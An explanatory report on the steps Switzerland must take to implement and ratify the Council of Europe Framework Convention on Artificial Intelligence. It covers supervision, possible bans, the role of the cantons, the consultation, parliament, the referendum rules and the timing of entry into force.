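Article 26 requires each Party to establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms to oversee compliance with the Convention. Switzerland could therefore create an AI authority or give the task to existing bodies. These mechanisms must act independently and impartially and have sufficient powers, expertise and resources. If a Party has several, they must be able to cooperate effectively.

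Existing bodies already provide much of the oversight. The FDPIC supervises how companies and federal bodies handle personal data, the financial regulator FINMA oversees banks and insurers, and Swissmedic monitors medical devices. Relying on them would make use of their expertise, and a bank would not have to explain its credit program to another authority. But none of them has a general mandate to oversee how AI affects fundamental rights. The FDPIC has no obvious role in the customs example, because the program processes no personal data. Discrimination by a private employer is also not primarily a data protection matter.

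A new authority could fill these gaps and build technical expertise in one place, but it would cost more and overlap with FINMA, Swissmedic and the FDPIC. Distributed supervision fits better with the Federal Council's preference for sector rules, but it would need one body to take cases outside every other mandate. Parliament would also have to decide what powers supervisors should have, since OFCOM's minimal option let them investigate but not necessarily impose sanctions.

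### Possible bans

The Convention does not itself ban any AI system, but Article 16(4) requires each Party to consider a moratorium, a ban or another measure for uses it judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The FOJ also refers to Article 7, which requires respect for human dignity and individual autonomy, so AI must not contribute to dehumanising people.

Article 36 of the Constitution already bars the state from restricting a fundamental right without a legal basis or violating the core of that right. An AI system that did either would be unlawful even without a specific ban. The FOJ therefore considers a ban in the public sector essentially symbolic unless voters put it in the Constitution, since parliament could repeal a statutory ban at any time. Alternatively, the law could allow certain uses only after parliament has passed a statute authorising them.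 The Data Protection Act already contains a comparable rule for federal bodies that process sensitive data.

Calling a ban "symbolic" is perhaps too dismissive. Under a clear ban, an office would know not to buy a system, whereas someone who relies on Article 36 may have to argue in court about how severe the interference is. But the FOJ is right that the private sector has the greater need for explicit rules, because Article 36 does not apply there. It gives emotion recognition and social scoring (rating people on their behaviour) as examples of practices that Switzerland could ban. Parliament would have to define these precisely and settle the exceptions. If the definition of emotion included tiredness, for example, a ban on emotion recognition could prohibit car systems that detect when a driver is falling asleep.

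### General rules and sector rules

In October 2026 the Federal Council confirmed its plan to amend the law sector by sector where possible and reserve general rules for areas that affect fundamental rights. Swiss IT Magazine gives data protection, transparency and non-discrimination as examples of such areas. A duty to disclose partly automated decisions would suit a general rule, since the problem is much the same in a bank and a tax office. Rules on what a doctor must tell a patient about a diagnostic system fit better in health law.

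On 28 October 2026, OFCOM published a report on current and planned measures in various sectors, based on a survey of all federal offices. Inside IT describes the exercise as a stocktake of where authorities work with AI and where risks exist.

Many federal offices also wanted common rules, according to an earlier OFCOM survey. For its *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024), OFCOM contacted 66 federal bodies and received 41 replies. Eighty per cent of respondents said a purely sectoral approach was not enough. They feared that sectors would regulate at different speeds and end up with conflicting requirements, and they thought a common approach would make better use of money and expertise. They also wanted compatibility with EU law.

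The 80 per cent figure should be treated with some caution. If all 41 bodies answered the question, it represents about 33 of them, or half of those that OFCOM contacted. Offices with little interest in AI may have been less likely to reply, and each respondent could define AI as it wished. Still, respondents in very different fields named similar problems, especially data protection, discrimination and a lack of transparency. The Federal Council now plans general rules in these areas. The respondents did not reject sector rules, and OFCOM concluded that questions specific to one sector should be handled within that sector.

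The planned law on large online platforms shows how a sector rule can overlap with a general one. OFCOM is responsible for this law, which is separate from the FOJ's work on AI. ICTjournal's *Réseaux sociaux* (2026) reported that, after the consultation, the Federal Council decided to strengthen the protection of minors by requiring large platforms to assess risks and by banning advertising based on profiling. A platform that recommends videos with AI could then need a platform risk assessment, a data protection assessment and an AI impact assessment for the same system, and might have to describe the same algorithm in each unless the laws are coordinated.

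### What this means for the cantons

The 26 cantons run much of the public administration, including police forces, most public schools and many hospitals. Ratification would commit Switzerland as a whole, but amendments to federal law would not apply to all of these bodies. Article 22 of the Data Protection Act applies to companies and federal bodies, so a broader assessment under that article would not cover a cantonal police force. Cantons generally have their own laws on data protection and administrative procedure. The Constitution's guarantees, such as the right to a hearing, also apply to the cantons, but provide little guidance on when to test an AI system or how to document it.

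The extent of the work is unclear because the FOJ did not examine cantonal or communal law. Some cantons may already require a suitable assessment, but others may not. This matters because the treaty's strictest duties concern the state. If the federal government amended only its own laws, a person could have better protection against a program used by federal customs than against one used by her cantonal police.

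The Bern University of Applied Sciences advises public administrations to prepare early for the Convention. The canton of Geneva has begun work on an AI strategy. It commissioned researchers at the University of Geneva to study AI and digital sovereignty, and they made 22 recommendations for the strategy, according to ICTjournal's *La future stratégie IA de Genève face au défi de la confiance* (2026). Several concern the protection of individuals and control over the systems the administration uses. A strategy does not create enforceable rights, so Geneva may still have to amend its laws.

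## From public consultation to entry into force

Before the Convention can bind Switzerland, the Federal Council has to consult the public on a draft law. Parliament must then approve the treaty and the law, and voters may demand a referendum. The Federal Council can deposit the ratification document in Strasbourg only after these steps. The Convention will still have no force until enough other signatories have ratified it.

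### The consultation

The Constitution makes consultation on the AI bill compulsory because the bill is both important legislation and a significant treaty. Article 147, as translated in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation* (1999), requires the authorities to invite the cantons, political parties and interested groups to comment on both.

Swiss IT Magazine reported on 28 October 2026 that the consultation would open in spring 2027. No official reason for this date appears to be public. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, the original deadline of the end of 2026 applied to the draft, not to the opening of the consultation, so the delay may be small. If the Federal Office of Justice finished the draft in December, it could still go out for consultation in spring.

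The consultation must last at least three months. Article 7 of the Consultation Procedure Act, reproduced in Omnilex's *Federal Act on the Consultation Procedure*, adds one week if the period includes Easter and three weeks if it includes 15 July to 15 August. If the Federal Council opens the consultation on 1 April 2027, just after Easter, it can close it on 1 July, but if it waits until 20 May, the consultation must run until at least 10 September. The government can shorten the period only if the project cannot wait, and it must explain the urgency, which would be hard to do for a treaty with no ratification deadline.

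Any person or organisation may submit an opinion, even without an invitation from the government. The procedure is meant to show whether a project is factually sound, workable and acceptable to the public (droit-bilingue.ch, *Federal Act of 18 March 2005 on the Consultation Procedure*, 2005). The cantons' replies will be especially useful on whether the project is workable, because much of the practical side of carrying it out would fall to them.

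Under Article 8 of the Act, the authorities must consider and evaluate the opinions and summarise the results in a report. The Federal Council may keep a provision that most respondents dislike, but a consultation can change a bill, as the consultation on large online platforms did.

### The dispatch and the work in parliament

The Federal Council then sends parliament its final proposal with a dispatch, a detailed explanatory report. Article 184(2) of the Constitution requires it to submit the treaty for approval, and Article 181 allows it to propose the implementing law. Article 141 of the Parliament Act lists what a dispatch must cover, including the effects on fundamental rights, the relationship with European law, the alternatives raised during the preparatory work, and the costs for the federal government, cantons and communes. The dispatch should therefore contain the first official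 estimate of what the Convention will cost the cantons.

A committee of each chamber examines the proposal before the full chamber debates it. The National Council and the Council of States deliberate separately, and under Article 156 of the Constitution a decision needs the agreement of both. If they pass different versions of the bill, it goes back and forth between them. If differences remain after three rounds, a conciliation conference of members from both chambers looks for a compromise.

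Parliament has much more freedom over the law than over the treaty. Article 166(2) of the Constitution gives it the power to approve treaties, but it cannot rewrite a text that other states have already signed, so it can only accept or refuse the Convention. In the law, it can reduce the range of companies that must carry out impact assessments, or give the supervisors stronger powers than the Federal Council proposed. Most of the argument will therefore probably be about the law.

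The current parliament is unlikely to decide on the bill. Switzerland elects a new one in October 2027, weeks or months after the consultation closes, and the Federal Council must evaluate the replies and write the dispatch before parliament can take up the bill. Some of the members now working on AI may no longer be in parliament by then.

Members of parliament have nevertheless started to prepare. Almost 30 of the 246 have founded a parliamentary group on AI, as Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reported on 5 October. They chose the timing because the consultation is approaching and an international AI summit is due in Geneva in June 2027. The group's president, Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party, wants good conditions for innovation and clear guardrails "where they are necessary". The software company Salesforce and the user association SwissAI support the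 group, so its members will hear from business early. They also plan to talk to experts from academia and civil society.

Other initiatives in autumn 2026 concerned severe risks from the most capable AI models. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Daniel Schurter, watson, 2026) reported that National Council members from all parliamentary groups wanted the Geneva summit to focus on global AI risks. The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories went further with a motion asking the Federal Council to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement, as ambitious as possible, to control such risks. The Federal Council rejected the motion in November but partly shared the signatories' concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

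These initiatives are weak evidence of how parliament will vote on the Convention, because a member can want international limits on the most powerful models and still oppose new duties for a Swiss insurer. But they suggest that some members will find the bill too modest, while business groups such as economiesuisse want to keep its binding part small. If the consultation opens in April or May, it will still be running during the summit, and the overlap could draw more attention to a rather technical draft.

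### Why voters may have the last word

Swiss voters can challenge the Convention because it requires new federal law. Article 141 of the Constitution provides for an optional referendum on certain acts and treaties. If 50,000 voters or eight cantons request it within 100 days of the official publication, the people vote. The text on droit-bilingue.ch lists three kinds of treaty that are open to this challenge:

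- treaties of unlimited duration that a state cannot terminate;
- treaties under which Switzerland joins an international organisation;
- treaties that contain important legislative provisions or need federal legislation to implement them.

The Federal Council has said that Swiss law must change before ratification, which puts the Convention in the third group. It does not belong to the first group, because Article 35 lets a Party withdraw at any time with about three months' notice, or to the second, because it does not create an organisation for Switzerland to join.

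The rule exists because a treaty can have the same effect as a statute. If parliament passed an act requiring banks to explain automated credit decisions, voters could demand a referendum on it. Without Article 141, the government could agree to the same duty in a treaty and then present the act as an international obligation that nobody could refuse. In *Democratic Participation in International Lawmaking in Switzerland after the ‘Age of Treaties’*, the legal scholar Anna Petrig uses the term "parallelism" for the underlying idea that international law should have the same democratic legitimacy at home as domestic law. Switzerland has gradually put this idea into practice since the late 1990s.

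A simple majority of those voting would decide the referendum. The Constitution also requires a majority of the cantons for some decisions, such as joining a supranational community like the EU, but the Convention involves no such decision.

The amendments to Swiss statutes are also open to referendum, since they are federal acts. Voters could therefore face two questions and answer them differently. If they accepted the treaty but rejected the law, the Federal Council could ratify a convention that Switzerland would be unable to carry out properly. In the opposite case, Switzerland would have the new rules without being a Party.

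Article 141a(2) of the Constitution offers a way around this. According to the translation on droit-bilingue.ch, parliament may include the amendments that implement a treaty in its decision to approve it, so there is one decision and at most one vote. But voters then cannot vote on the two parts separately. Someone who supports the Convention but thinks the duties for companies go too far would have to accept both or reject both.

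The article covers only amendments that implement the treaty, so changes that go beyond the Convention would probably need a separate bill. This could be an advantage, because a dispute over those changes would then not endanger ratification.

The Federal Council will propose whether to combine the two parts, but parliament decides. The same question arose over the package of agreements between Switzerland and the EU, where officials call such a combination "vertical bundling". According to a fact sheet from the FDFA, the foreign ministry, parliament is not bound by the Federal Council's proposal on that package.

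If nobody collects enough signatures for a referendum, the approval becomes final once the 100 days have passed. If a committee does, the vote takes place on a regular federal voting day, which adds at least a few months. If voters rejected a combined bill, Switzerland would remain a signatory but could not ratify the convention, and the government would have to start again with a different law or give up the plan.

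### Depositing the ratification document

Once parliament and, if necessary, the voters have approved the Convention, the Federal Council can ratify it under Article 184(2) of the Constitution and deposit the ratification document in Strasbourg, together with the private-sector declaration. Parliament can influence this declaration because its decision approving a treaty can set out what the government must declare when it ratifies.

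Switzerland will also have to decide whether to use the federal clause in Article 33 of the Convention, which lets a federal state limit its obligations to those compatible with the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states. The Convention must still apply in full to the central government. Where the constituent states alone can legislate and have no constitutional duty to do so, the central government must recommend the provisions to them and encourage them to act.

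This is the only reservation the Convention permits, and a state can make it only when it signs or ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* entry records none for Switzerland, so its last opportunity to make one will be when it deposits its instrument of ratification. The reservation would make ratification easier if some cantons were slow to adapt their laws, but it would also weaken the Convention at the level of government many people deal with. Swiss cantons already have to respect international law under Article 5(4) of the Constitution, so the case for the reservation does not look strong.

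### How long an earlier treaty took

Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, gives an idea of how long this process can take. Switzerland had to revise its Data Protection Act before it could ratify that treaty.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Consultation on the draft law | 21 December 2016 to 4 April 2017 |
| Dispatch on the Data Protection Act | 15 September 2017 |
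| Signature of the treaty | 21 November 2019 |
| Dispatch on the treaty | 6 December 2019 |
| Parliament approves the treaty | 19 June 2020 |
| Parliament passes the Data Protection Act | 25 September 2020 |
| The Act enters into force | 1 September 2023 |
| Switzerland ratifies the treaty | 7 September 2023 |

Switzerland took more than six and a half years to get from the start of the consultation to ratification, even though nobody forced a popular vote. At the same pace, a consultation opening in April 2027 would lead to ratification around the end of 2033.

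That is probably too pessimistic. The Data Protection Act was a complete revision, and parliament split the project in two, which took extra time, whereas the AI bill may consist mainly of additions to existing statutes. But almost three years of the delay came after parliament had finished, because the government still had to write the detailed ordinance and companies wanted time to adapt. Switzerland then ratified six days after the Act took effect. If the Federal Council again waits until the new law is in force, ratification may still be slow even if parliament decides quickly.

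### When the Convention itself enters into force

The Convention's entry into force also depends on other signatories. Under Article 30(3), five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must consent to be bound. The Convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed.

The EU was the first to ratify the Convention, on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had given its consent in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU's ratification counts towards the five required for entry into force, but not towards the three that must come from member states, because the EU does not belong to the Council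 of Europe. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch register showed 21 signatories and one ratification, so the Convention still needed four more ratifications, including three from member states.

Bosnia and Herzegovina provided one of these ratifications on 28 October, the same day the Swiss government published its progress report. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records it as the only new step on the AI Convention that month. **The Convention now has two ratifications and needs three more, at least two of them from member states.** The November list, as of the 26th, shows no further ratification. The Convention therefore cannot enter into force before 1 March 2027.

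Some websites misreport the Convention's status. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) states in an August 2025 update that the Convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025, and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it. According to the treaty register, the United Kingdom and Norway have only signed the Convention, and France has not signed it.

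Fifteen of the 21 signatories are member states of the Council of Europe. Bosnia and Herzegovina has already ratified, and the other 14, including Switzerland, could still supply the missing ratifications. The date of signature is a poor guide to which state will ratify next. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified less than eleven months after signing, ahead of Norway, Iceland and the United Kingdom, which had all signed on the first day.

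No EU country has signed separately. The Convention provides for EU members becoming Parties, since Article 27(2) requires them to apply EU rules among themselves. Whether they may join alongside the EU depends, under EU law, on how far the AI Act has given the Union exclusive power to conclude treaties on the subject. If they cannot, the three Council of Europe member states needed for entry into force will have to come from outside the EU. This makes a Swiss ratification more valuable than it would be for most Council of Europe treaties.

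### Two worked examples

Suppose that Switzerland deposits its ratification document on 15 May 2030. This date is only an illustration.

**Switzerland is among the first five.** Switzerland is the fifth to ratify, after the EU, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Norway and Japan. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Norway and Switzerland are the three Council of Europe member states required. The three-month waiting period ends on 15 August 2030, so the Convention enters into force for all five on 1 September 2030.

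If Canada had ratified instead of Norway, there would still be five ratifications, but only two from member states, and Switzerland would have to wait. If Iceland then ratified on 20 November 2030, the three-month period would end on 20 February 2031 and the Convention would enter into force on 1 March 2031.

**Switzerland joins later.** Three more signatories, including two member states, bring the number of ratifications to five on 10 March 2027, and the Convention enters into force for those five on 1 July 2027. Switzerland deposits its instrument of ratification on 15 May 2030. Under Article 30(4), the same waiting period runs from that date, so the Convention binds Switzerland from 1 September 2030, regardless of how many other states have joined.

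Joining later could reduce Switzerland's influence but would not reduce its obligations. The Conference of the Parties must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the Convention's entry into force, in this example by 1 July 2028. It also decides the format of the Parties' reports. Switzerland would have no vote on these rules while it was only a signatory, but it would have to submit its first report under them by September 2032.
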